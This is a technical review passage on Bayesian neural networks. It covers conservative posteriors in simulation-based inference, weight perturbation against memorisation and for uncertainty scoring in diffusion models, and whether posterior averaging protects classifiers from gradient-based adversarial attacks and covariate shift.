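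Delaunoy and colleagues ran experiments on four standard test problems, including an epidemic on a grid and a population of predators and prey, with budgets starting at around ten simulations. They trained the posterior by mean-field variational inference and averaged 100 sampled networks. They compared the result with a single flow of the same design, an ensemble of five flows, and "balanced" flows, which have a penalty that makes them more conservative. The single flow served as a baseline, which Trippe and Turner's study lacked.

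The Bayesian flow was conservative, or nearly so, even with about ten simulations, while the other methods were often overconfident with few simulations. In one illustrated case with few simulations, the single flow's 95% region excluded most of the parameter values that later turned out to be plausible, while the Bayesian flow's very wide region included them. Delaunoy (2024) is more cautious in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same experiments. Coverage sometimes fell slightly below the target, and no theorem rules this out.

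The drawback is a loss of sharpness, which Delaunoy and colleagues measured by the log-density that the flow assigns to the true parameters. The Bayesian flow needed more simulations than the others to do equally well on this measure, up to a few orders of magnitude more according to the thesis. In these tests, the averaging and its prior made the flow less overconfident without making its density more accurate. A flow that stays close to $p(\varphi)$ is safe but gives the scientist little new information.

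Delaunoy and colleagues recovered much of the sharpness by multiplying the KL term in the training objective by a temperature of $T = 0.01$. This is equivalent to keeping the KL term at full weight and counting the log-likelihood 100 times, as if ten simulations were a thousand. The sharper flows were sometimes overconfident, though less so than a single flow. The advice in both works is to raise the temperature if the flow is overconfident and lower it if the predictions are too vague. Following this advice requires spare simulations to check coverage, and a low simulation budget leaves none.

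It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging and how much from the prior. With ordinary Gaussian priors, the Bayesian flow did about as well only after the prior's width was carefully tuned. The wrong width led to poor calibration or prevented the flow from learning at all. The Bayesian average also had 100 members and a purpose-built prior, while the ensemble it was compared with had five members and ordinary random starts. An ensemble with the same prior would make a fairer comparison.

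The experiments also show that disagreement among members can be a misleading warning sign. Delaunoy and colleagues split the total uncertainty into the average spread of each member's distribution and the disagreement among members. With the fewest simulations, disagreement was low because all members were still close to $p(\varphi)$. It rose as the members began to learn different things, then fell as more data made their distributions similar. Judged by disagreement alone, the flow would have seemed well trained when it had learned least. The total uncertainty was high throughout that early phase, so the averaged distribution remained reasonably reliable.

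The most realistic test, from cosmology, was to infer the density of matter in the universe and how unevenly that matter is spread. Delaunoy and colleagues used simulations from a collection of 44,100 that took over 35 million processor hours to produce, or roughly 800 hours each. They trained on up to 1,800 simulations and tested on 200, reducing each simulated universe to 24 numbers that describe how galaxies cluster. At $T = 1$ the Bayesian flow was too vague to be useful. At $T = 0.01$, which departs from Bayes' rule, it was conservative where the same flow with a single weight setting could be overconfident, and it also gave the true parameters a higher density. A few hundred simulations were enough for good results.

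Computation matters less in this field than elsewhere, because running 100 networks for each prediction takes very little time compared with a simulation that takes 800 hours. Where simulations are easier to produce, correcting the coverage after training is simpler than averaging over networks. A scientist can set some simulations aside, measure how often the flow's regions contain the true parameters, and widen the regions until they contain them often enough. Delaunoy notes that one version of this, conformal prediction, is the only method discussed in the thesis that has a guarantee for finite samples. The guarantee holds on average over observations, so the region for the one universe that astronomers can observe may still be too small.

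## Memorised and poor samples in diffusion and flow-matching models

When a normalizing flow overfits, its likelihood on held-out data falls. An overfitted diffusion or flow-matching model tends to reproduce its training examples, and even a model that copies nothing produces some images with obvious faults. Researchers have used a posterior over the weights to address both problems. They reduce copying by generating samples from perturbed versions of the trained network. To catch faulty images, they still generate from the original network and use the perturbed versions only to judge its output.

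### Why a perfect fit copies the training set

In diffusion training, the network receives a noisy input $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t z$ and estimates the clean example $x_0$ behind it. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of all clean examples, weighted by how probable each one is given $x_t$. The training loss covers only $N$ examples $x^1, \dots, x^N$, however, so its exact minimiser averages over those alone. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

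$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x^i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_t - \alpha_t x^i\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the training points are −1.5 and 1.5, the noisy input is 0.3 and $\alpha_t = 1$. At noise level $\sigma_t = 1$, the nearer point has weight 0.71 and the estimate is 0.63. At $\sigma_t = 0.3$, its weight is 0.99995 and the estimate is 1.4999. Generation ends at very low noise, where a single training example has nearly all the weight, so the samples are copies. The exact minimiser of the flow-matching loss behaves in the same way.

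A better optimiser makes memorisation worse. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the true score has a higher training loss than the memorising score. The gap equals the mean squared difference between the two scores, measured on noised training data. For data in well-separated clusters, the gap stays large at low noise levels even if the number of examples grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. A diffusion model therefore produces new images only because its network does not reach the minimum training loss. Perturbing the weights deliberately keeps the network away from that minimum, but the extra loss may result in either new images or only noise.

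The measured amount of copying depends on the threshold $c$ in the memorisation ratio. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use $c = 1/3$ for images, so a sample counts as a copy if the closest training example is at most 58% as far away as the second-closest. Buchanan and colleagues use $c = 1/9$, which lowers that limit to 33%. A blurry replica can therefore count as a copy in the first study but not in the second.

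### Perturbing a trained generator

Gegenfurtner and colleagues approximate their Gibbs posterior around a trained network with weights $\theta^*$. The ordinary Laplace approximation draws a random step $v$ from $N(0, H^{-1})$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta^*$, and moves the weights in a straight line to $\theta^* + v$. The new weights then stay fixed while the model turns noise into a sample. A small step changes the velocity at each point $x$ and time $t$ by about $v^\top \nabla_\theta u_{\theta^*}(x,t)$, so the same noise vector produces a different sample.

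A straight step can ruin the model because the curvature at $\theta^*$ describes the loss only nearby. Take a network with two weights and the loss

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + 50\,(b - a^2)^2$$

The minimum is at the origin, where the curvature in the $a$ direction is 1. Under the Laplace approximation, a step from there to $(1,0)$ is one standard deviation and should raise the loss by 0.5. The actual loss at $(1,0)$ is 50.5, because the floor of the valley curves away to $(1,1)$, where the loss is 0.5.

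The Riemannian Laplace approximation, which Bergamin and co-authors introduced in 2023, bends the path. It treats the loss as the height of a surface above weight space and follows a geodesic, a locally shortest path on that surface. The path starts at $\theta^*$ with velocity $v$, and its position in weight space, $\alpha(t)$, obeys

$$\ddot{\alpha} = -\,\frac{\dot{\alpha}^\top H(\alpha)\,\dot{\alpha}}{1 + \|\nabla L(\alpha)\|^2}\;\nabla L(\alpha)$$

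The position at $t = 1$ is the new weight setting. Where the loss curves upwards along the path, the acceleration points downhill. In the two-weight example, a geodesic that starts along $a$ soon bends towards the valley floor. In directions where the loss is flat, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the geodesic is nearly straight.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that the geodesic never ends further from $\theta^*$ than the straight step. Both paths have length $\|v\|$, but part of the geodesic's length goes into climbing the loss surface. With one weight and the loss $50\theta^2$, a straight step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while a geodesic of the same length stops at about 0.042 and raises it by 0.09. But for a quadratic loss, the ordinary Laplace approximation is already the exact posterior, so the geodesic version is too narrow. The geodesic does less damage partly because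 it moves the weights less, and shrinking the straight steps would have some of the same effect.

A second theorem describes which samples stop counting as copies. Suppose a sample lies on the line between its two closest training examples, at distance $d_1$ from the nearer and $d_2$ from the other, and a perturbation moves it a distance $\delta$ towards the further one. It escapes the memorisation count if

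$$\frac{\sqrt{c}\,d_2 - d_1}{1+\sqrt{c}} \;<\; \delta \;<\; \frac{d_2 - \sqrt{c}\,d_1}{1+\sqrt{c}}$$

With $c = 1/3$ and two training examples 10 units apart, a sample 3.5 units from the nearer one stops counting as a copy after moving 0.16 units, while a near-perfect copy, 0.1 units away, must move 3.56 units. Small perturbations therefore mainly change the status of borderline samples, and the closest copies still count as copies. Gegenfurtner and colleagues offer the result only as a qualitative explanation. It also omits the opposite case, in which a perturbation moves a new sample close enough to a training example to count as a copy.

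### Tests on toy data and images

The first test used a known distribution, a mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with variance 0.1. The training set consisted of just those two centres, and the flow-matching model learned to reproduce them. Gegenfurtner and colleagues then drew 1,000 weight settings from each approximation and generated 1,000 samples with each network.

Both approximations copied less than the original model at every threshold $c$. The straight-step version copied least, but the geodesic version's samples matched the true distribution better. The velocity field also varied less across the geodesic networks and kept its left-right symmetry. When a single noise vector was passed through all 1,000 networks, the straight-step endpoints were more scattered and had shifted on average, while the geodesic endpoints clustered around the two centres.

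The memorisation ratio in this test should match that of the true distribution, so a lower ratio isn't necessarily better. A model with a much lower ratio is putting samples in the wrong places. At $c = 1/3$, a sample counts as new only if it falls within about 0.4 of zero or far outside both humps, where the true distribution has almost no mass. Over 99.9% of samples from the true distribution would therefore count as copies. At $c = 0.01$ the figure is about 66%, so small thresholds are more informative.

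The researchers trained a model on six two-dimensional points and moved its weights along the direction in which the loss is steepest. As the steps got longer, straight moves sent more samples into regions where the true distribution has little mass, while geodesic moves did much less damage.

For images, Gegenfurtner and colleagues trained a diffusion model on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, because a model trained on the full dataset had shown no memorisation. They perturbed only the first layer. They had to estimate the curvature from small batches and drop every direction where it was zero or negative. A few of the remaining directions were very steep, but most were nearly flat.

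Moving along the flattest of these directions left the images almost unchanged. Moving straight along the steepest one produced meaningless images. Following a geodesic in that direction instead kept the image quality but destroyed the variety, so that three different noise inputs all gave the same deer. The perturbed velocity field drew nearby paths to one endpoint. Gegenfurtner and colleagues leave avoiding this problem to future work.

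Gegenfurtner and colleagues also measured copying, using ten random perturbations and 100 images from each. Because CIFAR-10 contains duplicates, they compared the closest training image with the next ten instead of only the second. About 90% of the original model's images counted as memorised. Both kinds of perturbation lowered this share, though the study shows the reductions only in a plot. With larger steps, the geodesic version reduced copying more than straight steps did, the reverse of the one-dimensional result. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the numerical method for computing the geodesics is responsible. Only solvers with adaptive step sizes gave usable images. The researchers also discarded perturbations that took too long to compute, so the remaining networks may not represent the posterior well.

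The perturbed images looked like the same training pictures with noisy pixels. Gegenfurtner and colleagues acknowledge that the model arguably still memorises what the pictures show. Independent pixel noise adds about the same amount to the squared distance from every training image, which pushes the ratio of distances towards 1. Under the two-neighbour rule with $c = 1/3$, a perfect copy with added noise is no longer counted as memorised once the squared length of the noise exceeds half the squared distance between the two training images closest to the sample. Adding noise directly to the original model's output would have the same effect, so it would be a useful baseline for any claim that the posterior reduces copying. An averaged model copies as often as its members do on average, so averaging more of these networks would not help.

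### Flagging poor images

A posterior can also provide a quality score for each image. Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, built an early version with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a diffusion model. At each denoising step, this gives a variance for every pixel of the predicted noise $\varepsilon_t$. If the step has the form $x_{t-1} = a x_t - b\varepsilon_t$, the variance of the image becomes

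$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) - 2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, \varepsilon_t) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t)$$

plus the variance of any fresh noise that the sampler adds. Summing the final variances over all pixels gives one score per image. Estimating the covariance takes about ten extra network evaluations at each step. Kou and colleagues therefore skipped the calculation at most steps, which kept the total time to at most twice that of ordinary generation.

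Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, found that BayesDiff's uncertainty scores mostly reflected the background and were higher for more cluttered backgrounds, largely regardless of image quality. Pixel distance is a poor guide to visible differences, so they measured disagreement in what the images show instead.

They draw five weight settings from a last-layer Laplace approximation and run the whole sampler with each one, starting from the same noise $z$ as the original image. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, then converts all six images into feature vectors. The score is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these vectors, which up to a constant is

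$$u(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \log\big(s_j^2 + \sigma^2\big)$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ across the images and $\sigma^2$ is a small constant. A high score means that slightly different networks turn the same noise into different pictures. The posterior covers very little of the network: in ADM, one of the diffusion models in the tests, about 14,000 of 421 million weights.

To test the score, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with models trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 least uncertain. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated set covers. The baselines included a score by De Vita and Belagiannis, which measures how sensitive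 the model is to small random changes during generation. The realism and rarity scores use no posterior and compare each image with a reference set of real ones.

| Rule for keeping 10,000 images | FID, ADM | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT (%) | Recall, UViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Reaction to random changes | 11.39 | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
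| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 |

The new score clearly beat the older uncertainty scores, which barely improved on random choice. Its advantage over realism and rarity, which simply compare generated images with real ones, is less clear. It had the best FID on UViT but not on ADM, and its precision was lower than theirs. Combining it with realism lowered the FID on UViT to 7.60, so the two scores detect partly different faults. On a flow-matching model, filtering by uncertainty reduced the FID from 11.80 to 10.48. Selecting ADM's images by the model's own likelihood gave an FID of 11.86, worse than random choice, because simple pictures with clean backgrounds received higher likelihoods.

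Each score takes 250 network evaluations on top of the 50 that generate the image. Since the filter also discards one image in six, each image it keeps uses 360 evaluations instead of 50. Using one perturbed network and 25 steps reduces the total to 90. The FID of this version on ADM was 10.36, so it kept about four-fifths of the improvement.

Filtering improves the results by discarding uncertain images, but the remaining images still come from the original weights. Recall falls because some classes are more uncertain than others and lose more images. Filtering could also increase the share of copies. If the original network has memorised a picture, slightly perturbed networks will probably reproduce it too, and their agreement will give the copy a low uncertainty, so the filter will tend to keep it. Jazbec and colleagues suggest detecting memorised samples as future work but did not test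 it.

### A confidence score from a single run

de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing with Confidence*, avoid the repeated runs by building the uncertainty into training. In selected layers of a flow-matching model, each weight has a Gaussian distribution whose width is a multiple of its mean. A small extra network sets that multiple for each input and time, and learns to do so through the usual variational objective. During generation, the model follows the average velocity and calculates the variance of that velocity with formulas instead of sampling.

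This differs from an ordinary posterior over weights, which depends on the training data and does not change with each new input. The variance also tends to be high where a path could still lead to several outcomes, and some of that ambiguity would remain even with unlimited training data. De Kruiff and colleagues present the score as a property of one trained flow rather than disagreement between models.

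The method changes the generator as well as scoring its output. On handwritten digits, it reduced the FID from 5.17 to 4.22, slightly better than the 4.35 of an ensemble of five models. For generated crystals, the average energy above the most stable known alternatives did not change. The method increased the computation per sample by 0.3% for digits and 8% for crystals, but more than tripled it for a tiny two-dimensional model.

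The score was less convincing as a filter. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for identifying misplaced points on a checkerboard, misclassified digits, and crystals likely to be stable. For a random score, this area equals the proportion of such cases in the data.

| Score | Runs per sample | Checkerboard | Digits | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
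| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.55 | 0.11 | not tested |
| Variance, best simple summary | 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance, trained classifier | 1 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On digits, no simple summary of the variance beat random choice. A classifier that de Kruiff and colleagues trained on labelled examples of good and bad samples did better, but much of its information about quality comes from the labels. The ensemble was the best filter for digits, but it took five times the computation.

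The variance was more useful for choosing step sizes. With only five steps per digit, taking smaller steps where the variance was high lowered the FID from 12.7 to 7.6, without using labels or discarding any samples.

### Remedies for copying that need no posterior

More training data is the most dependable remedy for memorisation. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and used an image-recognition network to count samples that closely matched a training image. At their strictest threshold, meant to catch exact copies, the share of such samples was 57% with 300 training images, 43% with 1,000 and 0.08% with 3,000. However, they note that text-to-image models have memorised individual pictures even after training on billions.

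Shah and colleagues' own remedy targets small datasets. The overall structure of an image forms early in generation, at high noise levels, and the fine detail forms later. They therefore make one noisy copy of each training image and train the model only on these copies at high noise levels. They use the clean images only at low noise levels. The noisy copies stay the same throughout training, because if the noise changed with every pass, the network could average it out and recover the originals. The model can still copy fine detail, but it has less information from which to copy whole images.

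| Dataset and training images | Copies, ordinary (%) | Copies, noised (%) | FID, ordinary | FID, noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 43.4 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Faces, 300 | 47.9 | 29.9 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Faces, 1,000 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Faces, 3,000 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 6.42 | 6.46 |

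This is stronger evidence than the Bayesian image test provides, because copying fell while the FID stayed the same or improved. Training only on noisy data cut copying of the 300 faces further, to 10.6%, but raised the FID to 27.9. Shah and colleagues' method helps less as the dataset grows. It also did little on its own for a text-to-image model, where certain prompts trigger the copying, and it does not formally guarantee privacy.

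Smaller networks can store fewer training examples. Buchanan and colleagues studied this with synthetic data and denoisers built from a variable number of Gaussian components. Copying began abruptly as the number of components increased, and most samples were copies once it reached about 80% of the number of training points. They explain this by comparing the training loss of two solutions, one that represents the true distribution and one that stores as many examples as it has components. Beyond a certain model size, the solution that stores examples has the lower loss.

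*Provable Separations* applies the same idea to a transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It removes the 20% of attention heads that matter least at low noise levels, then trains the model a little further. This lowered the memorisation ratio, the share of samples that copy training images, from 73.8% to 68.6% and slightly improved FID. Removing heads at random lowered the ratio to 66.9% but made FID worse.

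The same paper tests weight decay on synthetic clusters. With 3,200 training points, a suitable amount of weight decay reduced copying and improved the likelihood of new data. With 10,000 points, there was little copying, and strong weight decay did harm. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so this benefit comes from the prior without any averaging. Gegenfurtner and colleagues used a uniform prior, so their method doesn't get this benefit.

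Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite research in which copying increases with training time, which is the basis for stopping early, but it is hard to know when to stop. They saved their CIFAR-10 model every 50 passes through the data and chose the version with the best FID, which still copied about 90% of the time. FID does not penalise copies, so a stopping rule needs to be based on a direct measure of memorisation.

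These studies count copies in different ways and don't compare their remedies with a weight posterior, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Perturbing the weights works on a finished model, whereas most alternatives require training a new one. But a Laplace approximation centred on a network that copies 90% of the time stays close to that network. It might work better if centred on a model trained on noised data, which would copy less to begin with.

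## The theory that averaging cancels adversarial gradients

FGSM and PGD find adversarial perturbations by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the members of a Bayesian network have gradients that point in opposite directions, these may cancel when averaged, leaving the attacks no gradient to follow. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this idea for classifiers. The theorem is correct in the limit it describes, but it guarantees much less protection than the paper's title suggests, and its proof does not carry over to density models.

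### Why the gradients should cancel

The argument starts from the observation that realistic images seem to lie near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images, which has one for every pixel value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images. Moving along the manifold leads to other realistic images, while moving off it leads to images unlike any in the training data.

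The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently wide network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface.
2. The loss is then constant along the surface, so any gradient that remains at a data point must point straight off it.
3. The data do not constrain the network off the surface. For every network with gradient $v$ at a given point, another network has the same outputs on the surface and gradient $-v$ at that point.
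4. Both networks fit the data equally well, so an uninformative prior makes them equally probable, and their gradients cancel in the posterior average.

For almost every $x$ on the surface, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big] = 0$$

Two simple networks show how this could help. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, so that $x_2 = 0$, and the class depends on the sign of $x_1$. Each network outputs a score $f$, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-f})$:

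$$f_A = 4x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad f_B = 4x_1 - 10x_2$$

At the data point $(1, 0)$, both networks give the correct class a probability of 98%. Moving $x_2$ to −0.5 lowers network A's probability to 27%, so the attack succeeds against A, but it raises network B's probability to 99.99%. The two probabilities average 63%, so the averaged prediction is still correct. An attack in the opposite direction fails for the same reason.

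Step 4 requires the networks with gradient $v$ to have the same total posterior probability as those with gradient $-v$, which is a stronger condition than each network having an opposite partner. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proves it for flat surfaces. The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. In regression, the average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum over training points, $\sum_i a_i\,k(x, x_i)$, where the kernel $k$ measures similarity. If $k$ depends on the product $x \cdot x_i$, its slope in a direction $v$ is proportional to $v \cdot x_i$. When $v$ is perpendicular to a flat surface that contains all the training points, all these products are zero.

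Bortolussi and colleagues extend the proof to classification and to the slightly more complicated kernels of wide networks. The off-surface slope of the average vanishes with any number of training examples, and only removing the slope along the surface requires unlimited data. They expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved surface, because distant training points usually have little effect on a prediction.

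A mirror argument gives the same result for fully connected networks of any width. Suppose the surface is flat and passes through the origin, and the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance. Reflecting these weights across the surface changes neither the outputs on the data nor the prior probability, so the posterior is symmetric under this reflection. The averaged output is therefore the same at a distance $t$ above the surface as at the same distance below it, and if it is smooth, its slope at $t = 0$ is zero.

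Bortolussi and colleagues measured these slopes for data on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average off-surface slope was 0.013 for a network sampled by HMC and 0.123 for a single conventionally trained network. With 16 units, the figures were 0.056 and 0.434. The mirror argument implies that the exact Bayesian average would be zero at either width, so the nonzero HMC slopes probably come from using a finite number of samples.

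### A flat point can still be fragile

As stated, the theorem about the loss holds without cancellation, because standard classification and regression losses cannot fall below zero. A smooth loss that equals zero at a data point is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero in every direction, even for a single network. Cancellation matters only for the gradient of the network's output, which can be large even where the loss is zero, and in practice for losses that are small but positive. Bortolussi and colleagues avoid this problem because their proof concerns the output.

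A zero slope at a data point also doesn't limit the loss a short distance away. Subtracting $40x_2^2$ from the scores of both networks in the example leaves their outputs and slopes on the surface unchanged, so the slopes still cancel. But at $x_2 = -0.5$, a perturbation of the same size as before, the scores are now −11 and −1. Both networks choose the wrong class, and the average probability of the correct class is 13%. PGD would not move if it started exactly at the data point, but many versions start from a small random displacement, where the average has a nonzero slope. Attacks that use no gradients can also find the weakness by trying nearby points.

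Real averages also use a limited number of members. If the members' off-surface gradients are independent, averaging 100 of them leaves a typical slope about a tenth as large as a single member's. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full-sized step however small that slope is. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the limit in their theorem is never reached in practice and that no rigorous test shows how close a given network is to it.

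The theorem also concerns a different gradient from the one an attacker should use. It concerns the mean of the members' loss gradients, but the classifier averages the members' probabilities before choosing a label, so the attacker should use the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. As with averaged densities, this gradient weights each member, here by the probability it gives the correct label. Suppose two members give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and their losses have slopes of +1 and −1. The mean slope is zero, but the averaged prediction's loss has a slope of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. In the theorem's limit, the two gradients agree on the surface because all members give the same probability there. They can differ when the fit is imperfect or the attack has already left the surface.

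Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, point out that following the mean of the gradients is the weaker attack for convex losses. They accept the theory in its infinite limit but dispute the experiments offered to support it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed gradient attacks that directly target the posterior predictive, to change either particular predictions or the whole distribution.

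The theorem also assumes exact posterior averaging, although Carbone and colleagues think other ensembles might have the same property. They expect no protection from networks trained on randomly resampled data, because resampling makes the networks differ along the surface rather than off it. Ensembles trained from different random starts are more promising. Melamed and colleagues show that, when the data lie on a flat surface, training a two-layer network leaves the off-surface part of its first-layer weights at its random starting values. If those values come from a symmetric distribution, the mirror argument also applies to the average over random starts, so the cancellation does not require Bayesian inference.

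Those untrained weights also explain why a single network is vulnerable. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the off-surface gradient at a data point is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $k/m$ is the share of hidden units that are active and $\ell/d$ is the share of input dimensions that lie off the surface. If both shares are one half, the bound is 0.35. That may seem small, but an image with thousands of pixels of ordinary brightness is a very long vector, and a perturbation that is short by comparison can change the label. Starting with smaller weights or adding an L2 penalty reduces the off-surface gradient. Either remedy needs only one network, and it reduces the sensitivity itself instead of balancing one network's sensitivity against another's.

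### Idealised models without adversarial examples

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) had earlier reached a stronger conclusion by a different argument. Its theorem covers all attacks, including those that don't use gradients, but it counts a wrong answer as adversarial only if the model is confident in it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a Bayesian model's uncertainty can show when to distrust its answers more than the claim that the model keeps giving the right label.

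The first condition is that the model fits every training example perfectly and shares all the invariances of the data. If shifting a picture of a cat never changes its correct label, shifting it must not change the model's output. The second condition is that the model becomes uncertain quickly enough away from the training examples and the transformed versions of them that these invariances allow. Gal and Smith measure this uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is high when the members are each confident but disagree.

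The proof divides the input space into two regions. The first consists of small balls around each training example and each permitted transformation of it. Within these balls the model stays confident and correct, because its output changes continuously. Outside them, the second condition makes the model uncertain, so there is no input on which it could be confidently wrong.

Gal and Smith illustrate the first condition with a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A model that is invariant to rotations needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point on them. For photographs, as Gal and Smith acknowledge, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the correct label, so nobody can check that a network is invariant to them all. A network that lacks some of these invariances might still be safe, but only because it would reject many ordinary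 images as unfamiliar. That kind of safety is useless, since a lookup table that rejected everything except its training images would also have it.

The second condition is even more demanding than it looks. If the model counts as confident when its probability for a class exceeds 0.9, the mutual information outside the balls must exceed 0.325 nats. At the edge of a ball, where the averaged probability is exactly 0.9, the mutual information can reach that value only if every member is completely certain and a tenth of them are certain of the wrong class. Ordinary networks can at best approximate this because their outputs change smoothly.

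Gal and Smith don't claim that an idealised network exists. They note that whether uncertainty grows fast enough depends on the architecture and the prior. They also found clear failures with Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, its uncertainty had "holes" far from the training data, where it confidently labelled meaningless images. HMC was uncertain about some of the same regions.

### Inputs that never varied in training

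Weights that the data leave undetermined can also make a Bayesian network less robust than an ordinary one. HMC had already lost its advantage over a single network on corrupted images, and *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Under covariate shift, test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs, but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

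If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it are always multiplied by zero and have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior also treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior. MAP training instead sets them to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

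Now suppose noise brightens the pixel to $c$ at test time. This does not affect the MAP network. In each Bayesian member, the pixel adds $c\,w$ to the input of a hidden unit, where $w$ is a random draw from the prior. With a prior width of 0.1 and 100 such pixels, each brightened to 1, the shift in each hidden unit's input has a standard deviation of 1. Moving the pixels three times as far raises the standard deviation to 3.

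These shifts would average to zero in a linear model, but most networks use rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit normally outputs 1, a random shift with a standard deviation of 1 raises its average output to 1.08, and one with a standard deviation of 3 raises it to 1.76. This change passes to later layers, and the members' predictions also scatter.

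The same thing happens whenever some fixed combination of pixels is constant in the training data, even if each pixel varies. In convolutional networks, the combination must be constant across all the small patches that the first layer processes. Shifting an image does little harm because it leaves most patches intact, while random noise disturbs nearly every combination.

On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP network, although HMC did better on clean images. The table shows the accuracy of a smaller, fully connected network on handwritten digits.

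| Test images | MAP (%) | Mean-field (%) | HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC approximates the posterior best but did worst on five of the six corruptions. Mean-field inference often understates the exact posterior's spread along a combination of pixels, and this error helps here. Izmailov and colleagues expect deep ensembles to be robust because each member is close to a MAP solution. With a convolutional network, deep ensembles stayed above 90% accuracy on foggy and brightened digits, while a Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior fell to chance.

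The same mechanism can hurt accuracy on clean images when data are scarce, because a small sample leaves many combinations of pixels constant by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and the MAP network was 66.4% accurate. With 100 digits, the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal. These results are evidence against the general claim that averaging helps most when data are scarcest, at least with the standard Gaussian prior.

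This result doesn't contradict the cancellation theorem. When the training data lie on a flat surface, both results follow from the same posterior, in which the off-surface weights keep their prior distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so the average slope at the surface is zero, but it is also wide, so predictions deteriorate further away. In the same idealised setting, the MAP network with a Gaussian prior has off-surface weights of zero, so off-surface perturbations of any size don't affect it. The theorem favours the average over a single network that has kept its random starting weights, which a penalty on weights would remove.

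Neither result applies exactly to real images, which vary at least slightly in nearly every direction. The corruptions are also usually much larger than adversarial perturbations, so they do not directly test resistance to attacks. But an attacker can always choose a perturbation at least as damaging as random noise of the same size.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in directions in which the training images hardly vary. For first-layer weights it is

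$$p(w) = N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

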